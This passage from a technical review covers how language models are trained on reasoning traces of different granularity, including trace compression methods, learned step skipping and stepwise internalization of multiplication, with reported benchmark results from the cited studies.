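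Gaps can also do harm that tests at familiar lengths don't reveal. In *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained six-layer networks to find the length of the longest increasing sequence that can be picked, in order, from a list of numbers. The training lists had 4 or 16 numbers, and the tests also included lists of 10. A network trained on full traces got 99.5% right at the trained lengths and 75% at the new one. A network trained only on answers got 97% right at the trained lengths but 14% at the new one. Even with ten million training examples, networks trained only on answers got about 30% right at new lengths.

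Accuracy at new lengths also fell when Wang and colleagues kept each step with a probability of only 30% to 50%. Early trials that dropped a fixed portion of each trace did badly too, so irregular gaps don't fully explain the result. But the networks started from random weights, and pretrained models may handle missing steps better.

### Which traces suit a small model

Developers often train a small model, the student, on traces from a larger one, the teacher. This is called distillation. The teacher's steps may be too large for the student to compute, or its traces too long for the student to follow.

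Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten students on 7,500 problems from MATH. They compared long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, with short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size. The scores for the Qwen2.5 students are averages over five mathematics tests:

| Student's parameters | Long traces | Short traces |
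|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8% | 19.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0% | 34.2% |
| 3 billion | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| 7 billion | 48.9% | 47.2% |
| 14 billion | 59.2% | 54.3% |
| 32 billion | 73.0% | 59.3% |

Llama students showed the same pattern, with long traces becoming better than short ones somewhere between 3 and 8 billion parameters. This seems to contradict the theory that stronger models do best with fewer steps, but the long traces differ in more than step size, since they also contain doubts, checks and new attempts. Li and colleagues found that the tokens most affected by fine-tuning were mainly stylistic, such as "wait" and "But". The result therefore shows that small students have trouble learning to reason at length, but not which step size suits them.

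Some of the differences are also less certain than they look. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student, more than 40% of the gap between long and short traces comes from two questions on AIME, a competition with 30 questions. Factors besides model size also matter. A 1.5-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics lost less from long traces than a general model of the same size, perhaps because it knew more mathematics.

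Mixing one part long traces with four parts short raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student to 45.9%, higher than training on either kind alone. But *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites work by other researchers in which small students became much worse after training on mixtures with even a small amount of long-trace data.

*Conscious Data Contribution via Community-Driven Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2025) compared levels of detail more directly. Students learned from detailed traces, minimal traces, or summaries by models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and their accuracy differed little, with no clear trend. The researchers suggest that extra detail stops mattering once a trace contains a minimum of reasoning. This is consistent with the gains from filling thought leaps if traces with those leaps fall below the minimum. A student may need a missing result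 but not a longer explanation of the results it already has.

### Shortening long traces for training

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 can write thousands of tokens for a single problem. Several methods shorten these reasoning traces and fine-tune a model on the shortened versions. The methods differ in how well they keep the results that later steps need.

*TokenSkip* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) deletes individual tokens from reasoning traces. The model first writes its own traces, and TokenSkip keeps those with correct answers. LLMLingua-2, a smaller model trained on GPT-4's labels, then scores the importance of every token. For each trace, TokenSkip randomly chooses a share of tokens to keep, from 50% to 100%, and deletes the least important ones. During fine-tuning, this share appears after the question, so that users can later choose how short a trace they want.

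In one example, Deanna is 26, Marcus is five years younger, and Marcus is half Leo's age. The shortened trace drops most of the words but keeps "26 - 5 21" and "2 x 21 = 42". It still includes both results, 21 and 42, so g stays at 1.

Light compression of this kind barely reduces accuracy. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct went from 313 tokens to 181 on GSM8K and lost less than 0.4 points. Asking Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 50% of the tokens had a larger effect, lowering its accuracy from 86.2% to 78.2%. The importance score doesn't measure whether a later step uses a number, so heavy compression may delete results as well as words. Some of the loss on MATH-500 could instead come from the limit on trace length, which Xia and colleagues also lowered in proportion to the chosen share of tokens.

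Fine-tuning controlled length much better than instructions did. When told to cut half its words on GSM8K, the original Llama model shortened its traces by only 11%, while the fine-tuned model at the 50% setting shortened its traces by 47%.

Another method deletes whole steps. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so a step has low entropy if the model gave nearly all the probability to a single token at each point in the step. *Making Slow Thinking Faster* (2025) prunes low-entropy steps from the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models, with a pruning ratio of 0.8. It fine-tunes on the shortened traces and then applies reinforcement learning with GRPO.

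Low entropy is a good sign that a step restates something, but routine calculations have low entropy too, so the entropy score doesn't distinguish between them. A model that is good at arithmetic will give almost all its probability to 14 after "5 + 9 =", and to 42 after "14 × 3 =", but the second prediction is easy only because 14 is already written down. Deleting four out of five restatements leaves g unchanged, while deleting four out of five explicit calculations raises it from 1 to 5.

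Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenSqueeze*, choose among complete traces and then shorten the wording. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and a fraction p of them are correct. From the correct ones, sorted by length, the researchers keep the shortest share q:

q = 0.2 × (1 − p)

If 10 of 40 attempts are correct, q is 0.15 and they keep the two shortest correct traces. If 36 are correct, q is 0.02 and they keep only the shortest, since they round up. Harder problems therefore contribute some longer traces. Compared with this rule, always keeping only the shortest correct trace lowered accuracy by 2.0 points on MATH-500 and 4.0 on AIME 2024. Some of the shortest correct traces presumably skip work that a model usually needs and reach the right answer partly by luck.

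The model then writes 64 alternative versions of each step, and Zhang and colleagues choose the shortest one that barely changes the model's predictions for up to 512 tokens of the following text. This test should protect results that the model needs. If a new version leaves out 14 and the model cannot compute it internally, its predictions for "14 × 3" will change and the version will fail. The shorter version may pass if the model can easily compute 14 internally. The test could therefore let steps grow, but only to about the size that the model can handle in a single pass. The exact limit depends on a threshold that the researchers chose by rough experiment.

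The final method combines SFT with direct preference optimization, which makes a preferred trace more likely relative to a rejected one, and gives extra weight to pairs with a large difference in length. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it shortened the average correct trace on MATH-500 by 51%, while accuracy fell from 92.8% to 92.4%. SFT alone on the same data shortened traces by 38%, with an accuracy of 91.8%.

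Most of the saving came from writing fewer steps. On MATH-500, the number of steps fell from 100 to 58, while the average step shrank only from 35 tokens to 31. Choosing shorter traces without rewriting them had already reduced the number of steps to 55, with no change in accuracy or in tokens per step. This suggests that the model mainly stopped writing repeated checks and failed attempts. If it had merged operations and still written them all out, its steps would have become longer. Step length would not reveal implicit merging, though, because that adds no tokens to a step, so some could still have occurred.

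In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) use a second model to decide where to cut a reasoning model's trace. They divide the trace into episodes, each ending where the reasoning model begins to check or reconsider its work. The second model, an ordinary instruction-following model, then tries the problem with no episodes, with the first one, with the first two, and so on. They train the reasoning model on its own trace, cut off at the first point where the second model succeeds. If the second model never succeeds, they keep the whole trace.

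If the answer has already appeared, such a cut removes only later checks. Otherwise, it may remove results that the reasoning model needs but the other model did not. A single success is also weak evidence, because for 68% to 75% of the problems, success with some number of episodes did not guarantee success with more.

Hint Tuning used only 1,000 training problems. It cut Qwen3-4B-Thinking's token use by 34% over five mathematics tests, but average accuracy fell from 59.3% to 56.4%, and accuracy on AIME 2025 fell by 11.9 points. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept its average accuracy with 35% fewer tokens. But the same model wrote longer traces on programming and science questions than it had before tuning.

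The amount that a method can safely remove depends on how long the traces were to begin with:

| Method | Model | Test | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenSkip, keeping 70% (Xia and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 503 → 349 | 48.6% → 46.7% |
| TokenSkip, keeping 50% (Xia and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 503 → 292 | 48.6% → 40.2% |
| TokenSqueeze (Zhang and colleagues) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 4,190 → 2,045 | 92.8% → 92.4% |
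| TokenSqueeze (Zhang and colleagues) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 13,337 → 9,189 | 55.5% → 57.5% |
| Hint Tuning (Fan and colleagues) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 4,098 → 1,944 | 92.6% → 92.5% |
| Hint Tuning (Fan and colleagues) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 12,959 → 9,899 | 53.8% → 52.5% |

After compression halved its output, the DeepSeek model still wrote about four times as many tokens on MATH-500 as the Llama model wrote before compression. The DeepSeek model's output probably had much more repetition to remove.

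Zhang and colleagues compared two of these methods on the same model. They took the traces they had selected for TokenSqueeze and shortened them by deleting tokens, as in TokenSkip. On MATH-500, the model trained on the shortened traces got 84.3% right, compared with 92.8% for a model trained on the original selected traces. Its correct traces were also longer, at 2,686 tokens instead of 2,180, even though its training examples were shorter.

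## Training a model to skip steps

In most of these methods, a program or a second model decides what to cut from a trace. A model can also shorten its own solutions if researchers ask it for fewer steps and train it on the attempts that still reach the right answer. The idea comes from psychology research on how people start to skip steps as they gain practice.

### Step skipping in people

Stephen Blessing and John Anderson studied this in *How People Learn to Skip Steps* (1996), using an invented version of algebra called Symbol Fun. Greek letters and other unfamiliar symbols stand for x, the constants and the four operators, and the goal is to get x alone on the left. Blessing (1996), in *The Use of Prior Knowledge in Learning from Examples*, explains that an artificial task lets researchers control what people know when they start. Blessing and Dronek (2006), in *The Effect of Einstellung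 on Compositional Processes*, give an example, which looks like this in ordinary symbols:

−x + A = B

−x = B − A

x = B + A

The first step moves A to the right. The second removes the minus sign before x and reverses the sign of A but not of B, so the rules differ from those of real algebra. Skipping a step means going straight from the first line to the last.

Blessing and Anderson had people think aloud as they worked, and concluded that skipping develops in two stages. People first stop writing a step but still do it in their heads. With more practice, they may stop doing it mentally too. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) cite the same study as evidence that learners stop mentioning worked examples as they gain experience. The researchers take this as a sign that people move from copying examples to applying rules.

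What people say aloud doesn't reliably show what they do mentally, so Blessing and Dronek tried another method. They had 26 students solve 96 problems each. Half had to leave out the middle line from the start, and the other half only after writing every line for 48 problems. At four points, the students also judged whether one line followed from another, and half of these pairs had a line missing in between. Students who had first practised writing every line fell further behind on the pairs with a missing line, and the difference was significant by the end. Blessing and Dronek infer that these students never stopped doing the skipped step mentally. People who are very good at the separate steps may gain little by merging them.

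The two kinds of skipping are just as hard to tell apart in a language model, because both produce the same trace. In arithmetic modulo 23, a network that writes (5 + 9) × 3 = 19 may compute 14 in one layer and multiply that by 3 in a later one, or it may have learned a rule that combines the two operations.

### How the training works

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, built a training procedure around this idea. Models have no deadlines and don't get tired, so the researchers used an instruction to make them skip. Their procedure has four stages:

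1. Fine-tune a model on full solutions. After each question comes the instruction "Solve it in n steps", where n is the number of steps in the solution.
2. Ask the model to solve the same training problems in one or two fewer steps.
3. Keep the answers that are correct and have fewer steps.
4. Add these to the original full solutions, train a new model on the mixture, and return to the second stage.

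In one example from the paper, the equation is A × B × x × C − D / F = 0. The full four-step solution moves D / F to the right and then divides by C, A and B, one at a time. The two-step solution does all three divisions in its second step, so g is 3 in that step and 2 on average.

As in RLVR, the model learns from its own successful attempts. But the update is ordinary SFT, so failed attempts are left out of the data and not directly made less likely. The model partly determines which steps to merge, unlike in training on fixed coarse examples. The full solutions also stay in the data throughout, so the model never has to stop writing steps entirely.

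The loop can begin only if the model sometimes succeeds with fewer steps. A cold start, in which the first model is trained only on full solutions, worked for an algebra task based on Symbol Fun. When asked to skip one step, Llama 2 7B always wrote the requested number of steps, but only 8.14% of its answers were correct. When it was asked to skip two, 2.77% were correct. This still gave the researchers about 550 short solutions to add to the 5,770 full ones. In later rounds, more than 90% of the shorter answers were correct.

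On the other two tasks, adding numbers and following directions, Llama 2 almost never produced fewer steps after a cold start. Liu and colleagues therefore used a warm start, which adds some solutions that people have shortened. For addition, they merged two single-digit additions into one two-digit addition. For directions, they left out pairs of turns that cancel, such as right and then left. Each shortened solution had only one such change. When the model then had to skip one step, 98% of its answers were correct in addition and 85% in directions. When it had to skip two steps in directions, it used the requested number of steps only 39% of the time.

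A user normally doesn't know how many steps a problem needs. After each round, the researchers therefore trained a separate model on the same mixture of full and shortened solutions, but without the instruction on how many steps to use. Each of these models determines its own step size, and all the test results below come from them.

### Results on three tasks

Liu and colleagues used Llama 2 7B and phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. Both are small by current standards. Each task had a test at familiar lengths and two tests with longer problems:

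- **Algebra:** training problems had up to 7 variables and 5 steps. The harder test had 8 or 9 variables, and the hardest had 10 to 14 variables and at least 9 steps.
- **Addition:** training numbers had up to 3 digits. In the harder test one of the two numbers had 4 to 7 digits, and in the hardest both did.
- **Directions:** the model gets a starting direction and a list of turns, and has to say which way it ends up facing. Training problems had up to 10 turns, the harder test 11 to 20, and the hardest 21 to 30.

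The table compares models trained only on full solutions with models from the fifth round. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Task | Test | Llama 2 accuracy | Llama 2 steps | phi-3-mini accuracy | phi-3-mini steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | Familiar | 99.9% → 99.8% | 3.19 → 2.43 | 99.6% → 99.9% | 3.19 → 2.75 |
| Algebra | Harder | 85.9% → 90.7% | 4.79 → 4.05 | 98.0% → 99.0% | 6.16 → 5.60 |
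| Algebra | Hardest | 7.9% → 8.1% | 11.57 → 10.92 | 4.1% → 11.1% | 10.01 → 7.98 |
| Addition | Familiar | 100% → 99.2% | 2.86 → 1.46 | 99.9% → 99.9% | 2.86 → 2.08 |
| Addition | Harder | 0.06% → 13.97% | 3.25 → 1.49 | 35.9% → 46.6% | 5.03 → 2.31 |
| Addition | Hardest | 0% → 4.8% | 3.69 → 2.06 | 5.4% → 15.0% | 5.44 → 2.59 |
| Directions | Familiar | 100% → 100% | 7.01 → 6.45 | 99.8% → 99.7% | 7.01 → 6.12 |
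| Directions | Harder | 90.0% → 89.3% | 15.77 → 14.87 | 91.5% → 93.7% | 15.46 → 14.44 |
| Directions | Hardest | 42.0% → 51.8% | 19.39 → 19.49 | 62.7% → 73.9% | 24.85 → 23.77 |

On problems of familiar length, both models learned to take larger steps with almost no loss of accuracy. If each step of a full solution counts as one operation, g for Llama 2 rose from 1 to about 2.0 in addition, 1.3 in algebra and 1.1 in directions. These are small increases on easy tasks, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on addition can probably easily add three-digit numbers in a single pass.

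Llama 2 also got better at computing the larger steps. The full solutions it was trained on contained only single-digit additions, but over the rounds it added more digits at a time and got more of these multi-digit additions right.

On the harder addition test, Llama 2's accuracy rose from almost zero to 14% while its solutions became less than half as long. A digit-by-digit solution to these problems needs at least four steps, but the original model wrote 3.25 on average, close to the number in its training examples. It must often have stopped before using every digit, and this seems to explain its failure much better than poor arithmetic does. With larger steps, a model can work through a long number without needing more steps than its training examples had.

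In one published example, the full solution to 3909 + 641 gives 1031, which is the sum of 390 and 641. Every addition was right, but the model had dropped the last digit of 3909. The shortened solution adds 9 and 1, then 90 and 64 with the carried 1, then brings in the remaining 3, and gets 4550. As in the error trade-off, fewer steps gave the model fewer chances to pick the wrong digits. But Llama 2 still got 86% of the harder additions wrong, and it wrote hardly more steps on average for long numbers (1.49) than for short ones (1.46). It may still have been stopping early on many of the harder problems.

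Nearly all of Llama 2's improvement in addition came in the first round. Accuracy on the harder test rose from 0.14% after the warm start to 14.4% one round later, then stayed between 14% and 17%. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model learns more from short solutions it has written itself than from ones written by people. That may be right, but the two kinds of solution also differed in step size. The handmade solutions merged only two digits, once per problem, while the first round cut the average at familiar lengths from 2.72 steps to 1.75.

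Some of the other gains are uncertain because results on long problems varied a lot between training runs. For phi-3-mini on the hardest directions test, the standard deviation across the three original runs was 18 points, larger than the gain of 11. The warm start alone had raised its accuracy to 71.8%. Llama 2's accuracy on the same test fell from 42% to 29% in the first round, then rose to 52%. Llama 2's gains on addition and phi-3-mini's on the hardest algebra problems are much larger than the variation between runs.

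In a longer experiment, the researchers trained phi-3-mini for nine rounds and let it skip up to four steps in algebra. Its accuracy on the hardest test reached just over 18%, and the number of steps fell until levelling off around the ninth round. In the main experiments, though, the last round was often not the best, and Liu and colleagues had no rule for deciding when to stop.

### Larger steps or more varied solutions

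Liu and colleagues conclude that learning to skip steps can help a model solve harder problems than those it trained on. The added solutions also mean more training, so they tested whether training on the full solutions for longer would have the same effect. With roughly equal numbers of updates, the results on the hardest tests were:

| Task | Full solutions, extra passes | Full and shortened solutions |
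|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 2.4% to 4.5% | 14.3% |
| Addition | 0% | 5.8% |
| Directions | 34.8% to 43.2% | 56.2% |

Longer training therefore doesn't explain the gains. In algebra and directions, the models that made the most passes over the full solutions did worst, which Liu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The size of the advantage in algebra is unclear, though, because the 14.3% is well above the 8.1% that Llama 2 averaged in the main results after the same number of rounds. That average is almost the same as the 7.9% of the original model, which had made only two passes.

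The comparison also leaves open whether the models benefited from larger steps or just from seeing several solutions to the same problem. A model can memorize the wording of a solution it sees many times, but it is more likely to learn what solutions have in common if it sees different routes to the same answer. Liu and colleagues describe the shortened solutions as a way of adding variety. They could have separated the two explanations by adding the same number of new solutions with no steps skipped, for example by doing the divisions in a different order.

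A second set of runs with phi-3-mini gives some support to the variety explanation. This model can learn to skip steps in addition problems from a cold start, and after five rounds it got 25% right on the hardest test, compared with 15% after a warm start. But it wrote 5.29 steps on average, barely fewer than the 5.44 of the original model, which got 5% right. Larger steps probably don't explain most of this gain over the original model, unless some solutions merged digits while others no longer stopped early, and the two changes largely offset each other in the average.

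The researchers also trained phi-3-mini on the shortened algebra solutions alone. It got 7.9% right on the hardest test, more than with full solutions alone (4.1%) but less than with a mixture of the two (11.1%). On the harder test, shortened solutions alone reduced accuracy from 98.0% to 93.7%. The mixture did best on both tests, which would fit with variety helping, but it also contained more examples.

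Learning to skip steps in some tasks can affect accuracy in others. Liu and colleagues trained phi-3-mini on all three tasks together, with shortened solutions for only two of them, and tested it on the third. Compared with training on full solutions for every task, accuracy in algebra rose from 44.5% to 56.9% on the harder test and from 1.9% to 7.1% on the hardest. On the addition task, accuracy rose on the harder test but fell on the other two tests. The number of steps in the third task hardly changed, so the model had not started to skip there. A general benefit from more varied data would fit these step counts better than a transfer of skipping ability, which is how Liu and colleagues interpret the higher accuracy.

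The method did not improve accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The researchers trained the model on problems with up to four steps and tested it on these and longer ones. After five rounds, accuracy had gone from 79.9% to 78.4% on the shorter problems. On the longer ones it had gone from 61.3% to 60.4%, after a low of 52.4% in the third round. The test included only 225 longer problems, so a one-point difference is weak evidence of a real change. Solutions to the longer problems became about 11% shorter. The model had difficulty producing correct answers in fewer steps, and its intermediate steps often contained errors.

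Unlike the three invented tasks, word problems may need a different kind of operation at each step. In the addition task, a model can practise the same merged step thousands of times, but a merged step in a word problem might combine a percentage with a subtraction, and the model may rarely see that combination again.

### Later methods

Some later methods test individual steps before removing them. *Skip-Thinking* (2025) trains a small model on traces divided into chunks. The method removes one chunk at a time, gives the model the question and the earlier chunks, and has it continue from the next chunk. It leaves the removed chunk out of the new training data only if the final answer is still correct. The researchers can repeat this until accuracy stops improving.

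This is a more direct check than asking for fewer steps, because it tests whether the model can do without a particular piece of text. But as with deleting low-entropy steps, g rises only if the chunk contained a calculation and not just a summary.

*SKIP* (2026) looks for the point at which a model can already answer. It inserts the words "The answer is" after a step and checks what the model writes next. In one example, the model fails after the first step but succeeds after the second, when only simple calculations are left. The method then uses preference learning to favour shorter traces. This training mostly removes redundant steps after that point, but it could also make the last step coarser if the model stops writing out the remaining calculations.

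A model may also cope with missing steps by filling them in. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) gave models partly completed solutions with steps removed, without training them on such gaps. Accuracy fell by about 2% on average, but by 15% for Ministral 3B, a small model. In one case, Ministral guessed an answer as soon as the supplied text ended. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out what was missing, wrote the steps and then solved the problem. Because Haiku wrote the steps out, its success doesn't show that it could do the missing work in a single pass.

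## Removing written steps one stage at a time

Stepwise internalization starts by training a model on full reasoning traces, then deletes more of each trace as training continues. Unlike the step-skipping method, it eventually removes every written step, so the model goes straight from the question to the answer. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) used it in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* to teach a 12-layer network to multiply two 9-digit numbers with 99% accuracy and no written working. Results on word problems are weaker, and some of the failures seem to come from unstable training rather than a limit on what fits into one forward pass.

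### The algorithm

Each training example has a question, a trace and an answer, and training starts as ordinary SFT on all three. The training program then deletes the first token of every trace, and the same model continues training on what remains. The program deletes a second token, then a third, until only the question and answer are left. With s tokens deleted, the loss is

loss = −log P(trace from token s + 1 onward, answer | question)

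and s grows with the number of training updates, t:

s(t) = ⌊Δ × t / T⌋

T is the number of updates in one pass over the training data, Δ is the number of tokens to delete per pass, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. Deng and colleagues used Δ = 8, so s reaches 4 halfway through the first pass and 8 at the end of it. The trace for a 9-digit multiplication has 246 tokens, so deleting all of them takes about 31 passes over 808,000 problems.

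The paper illustrates the stages with 12 × 34. The model reads and writes every number with the units first, so the question is "2 1 × 4 3" and the answer, 408, is "8 0 4". The full trace contains 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360.

| Stage | Trace | Answer | What the model no longer writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 | Nothing |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 | The units of 48 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 | 48 |
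| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 | 48 and the plus sign |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 | 48 and the units of 360 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 | 48 and the last two digits of 360 |
| 6 | (none) | 8 0 4 | 48 and 360 |

If the two multiplications and the final addition count as one operation each, g is 1 at stage 0, 1.5 at stage 2 and 3 at stage 6. Most stages remove only part of a result, so the hidden work grows by less than one operation at a time.

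### Why training can break down

Each deletion changes the task abruptly, which causes two problems. The first is in the optimizer, the part of the training program that turns gradients into weight changes. Deng and colleagues used AdamW, a common optimizer that scales the change to each weight using a running average of its recent squared gradients. After a deletion the gradients change suddenly and the old averages no longer fit, so the researchers reset the optimizer's stored averages whenever s increases.

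The model itself is also unprepared. It may fit the traces with s tokens missing perfectly and still do badly when one more token disappears, because it has never seen that format. Removal smoothing gives it some practice in advance by adding a random number o to s:

P(o) ∝ exp(−λ × o), for o = 0, 1, 2, ...

With λ = 4, the value used throughout, o is 0 about 98% of the time. In the other 2% of cases, the model trains on a trace that is at least one token shorter than the schedule requires.

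The researchers tested these choices on 7-digit multiplication. With the full method, accuracy fell to zero at one point but recovered. Without smoothing, it fell to zero after about 50 tokens were removed and never recovered. Without the optimizer reset, the same happened at about 100 tokens. Deleting 16 tokens per pass instead of 8 also made training fail.

Deleting tokens from the end of the trace worked much worse than deleting them from the front. Deng and colleagues suspect this is because the model can spread the work of missing first tokens over all the positions in the question. The last tokens depend on earlier ones, so their work would have to fit into the few positions between the end of the remaining trace and the answer.

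The ablations may overstate how much each choice matters, since the random seed alone can determine whether training succeeds. Two runs on 9-digit multiplication used the same setting as the main experiments, Δ = 8, and differed only in their seed. One model solved the task with its whole trace removed, and the other failed.

### Results on multiplication

The main experiments used GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and 117 million parameters. The table also includes MathGLM-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model that other researchers built for arithmetic, and GPT-4 with five worked examples in the prompt.

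| Model and method | 4 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, full trace | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Small, trained on answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Small, stepwise internalization | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| MathGLM-2B, no trace | 95% | 90% | – | – |
| GPT-4, with a trace | 77% | 44% | 3% | 0% |
| GPT-4, no trace | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

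On 9-digit problems, the internalized model was 11 times as fast as the model that wrote full traces. It was also more accurate on 9-digit problems than on 5-digit ones, probably because of luck in training, as the longer problems require far more work.

The network could not internalize the whole trace for 11-digit multiplication. With only part of the trace deleted, though, it solved more than 70% of the problems and ran four times as fast as it did with the full trace. Stopping the deletions early is therefore another way to set an intermediate step size, and the accuracy at each stage shows roughly how large a step the network can handle.

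In the earlier *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) first trained a teacher to write full traces. Its hidden vectors form a grid, with one row per layer and one column per trace token. The researchers took one vector per layer along the diagonal, trained a second network to predict those vectors from the question, and trained a third to turn them into an answer. On 5-digit multiplication, this gave 10% accuracy with the 12-layer GPT-2 Small and 96% with the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium. They suggested that the smaller model might have too few layers. Stepwise internalization later reached 95% with the same 12 layers, so the training method was probably what limited the earlier system.

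### Results on word problems

For GSM8K, the training set contained 378,000 problems, most of them generated by GPT-4, with traces reduced to bare equations of about 20 tokens. The last column shows how much of the accuracy gap the method closed between training on answers only and writing a full trace.

| Model | Full trace | Answers only | Stepwise internalization | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
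| GPT-2 Small | 41% | 13% | 30% | 61% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 44% | 17% | 35% | 67% |
| Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) | 74% | 28% | 31% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 38% | 51% | 43% |

The two larger models closed less of the gap, even though they have more layers. Phi-3's three-point gain is small enough that chance could explain most of it.

A replication in *CODI*, a paper on a competing method (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), produced worse results. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 19.0% after stepwise internalization, compared with 30.9% when trained on answers only. GPT-2 Small scored 3.2% after stepwise internalization on full-sentence traces of about 62 tokens, compared with 19.1% when trained on answers only. Stepwise internalization ends by training on questions and answers alone, so a limit on what a model can compute in a single pass should not leave it far below the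 answers-only baseline. A breakdown during training, like the one in the failed 9-digit run, seems more likely. Shen and colleagues blame the longer traces, which require more deletions.

### What an internalized model computes

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied how a network multiplies without writing down any steps. They trained the smallest network that could learn 4-digit multiplication by stepwise internalization but not from answers alone. It has two layers, each with four attention heads, which are separate mechanisms for reading from other positions. The network got 100% of problems right with stepwise internalization, but about 1% when trained on the same problems without traces. A 12-layer network trained without traces also got about 1% right.

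Long multiplication produces the answer one digit at a time. Number the digits from the units, so that a₀ is the units digit of the first number and b₀ that of the second. For digit k of the answer,

total_k = carry from digit k − 1 + sum of all a_i × b_j with i + j = k

The last digit of this total goes into the answer and the rest becomes the next carry. For 12 × 34, the first total is 2 × 4 = 8. The second is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the next digit is 0 and the carry is 1. The third is 1 × 3 plus the carry, which is 4, so the answer is 408.

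In a 4-digit problem, digit 3 depends on ten products, four of them directly and six through the carry. The network gathers them in two stages:

1. In the first layer, the heads at each position read one digit from each number and store information about that pair at the position.
2. In the second layer, when the network is about to write a digit of the answer, the heads read from the positions that hold the pairs it needs.

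To compute the hundreds digit, for example, the network needs a₂ × b₀, a₁ × b₁ and a₀ × b₂, as well as the smaller products that determine the carry. It has stored a₂ × b₀ at the position of b₀ and the other two at the position of b₂.

An attention head's output is a weighted sum of two vectors, one for each digit. This sum identifies a pair such as 3 and 4, and the feed-forward parts then presumably multiply them. Bai and colleagues could also read the totals from the second layer with a simple linear formula, much more accurately than in the network trained only on answers.

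The internalized network does little of this work in series, because none of the 16 products depends on another. The first layer can compute many of them in parallel, and the second can combine them. Success here is therefore weak evidence about chains of dependent operations, as it was with the nested sums of Wu and colleagues.

Writing the answer also helps in some of the ways that writing a trace would. The network writes up to eight digits, each in its own forward pass. When it writes the hundreds digit, it can use the two digits already written and the additional pairs it has stored at their positions. An 18-digit answer, as in 9-digit multiplication, provides even more passes. The answer to a word problem is typically a single token, so the model has to do nearly all the work before it writes anything. This may be one reason internalization works better for multiplication.

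### What ordinary training misses

The network trained only on answers quickly learned the first two digits and the last one, and later the third. It never learned the four digits in between, although all the remaining loss came from them. It got about 81% of individual digits right but almost no complete products. When the researchers changed a digit in the question, the network's predictions for the middle digits often did not change as they should have. Bai and colleagues conclude that training had settled on a solution that ignored some of the pairs it needed, and that small changes to the weights could not improve this solution.

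They then taught the same two-layer network without any traces. They attached a linear predictor to two of the second-layer heads and added its error to the loss:

loss = loss on the answer tokens + λ × mean squared error in predicting the totals

(Here λ is a weight and is unrelated to removal smoothing.) The network now learned the middle digits as well and got 99% right. It stored and retrieved pairs similarly to the internalized network, although one head also learned to read all the necessary digits at once.

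So two layers were enough, and the first network failed because it had no training signal for the intermediate results. Stepwise internalization supplies that signal as text and then removes it, while the extra loss applies it directly to the hidden vectors. Both methods require knowing the intermediate results in advance. Results from MathGLM-2B suggest that a large arithmetic model trained on problems of mixed difficulty does not need them, at least up to 5 digits.

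*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the long-range dependencies in multiplication come from writing numbers as a one-dimensional sequence, not from multiplication itself. When the digit products are arranged in a grid, a model with only 321 parameters can multiply by repeatedly applying a local rule. This is a fair point about the task, but repeating the rule takes many serial steps, so the result doesn't show what a transformer can do in one pass.

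When each step of a task depends on the one before, a model seems to carry out the steps in order across its layers. In *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs*, Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate strings through five steps between invented languages, with the phrasebooks in the prompt. They used a similar internalization procedure, after which the model wrote only a fixed number of identical "think" tokens before its answer. These tokens give the network more positions to work in, but because they are identical, they cannot carry a result back to the bottom layer. Altering the phrasebook for a later translation step changed the hidden vectors only in later layers, so the model had apparently learned to do the five steps in order, from lower layers to higher ones.

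Withdrawing the phrasebooks gradually also worked. Zhu and colleagues removed a growing share of the rules from the prompt until the model could translate without them. This took about a tenth as many examples as training without phrasebooks from the start.

### Masked self-distillation

Reasoning models write far longer traces than the ones in these experiments. At eight tokens per pass, deleting a 2,300-token trace would take nearly 300 passes over the data. *Masked Self-Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and colleagues, July 2026) avoids the long schedule by hiding a fixed share of the trace from the start.

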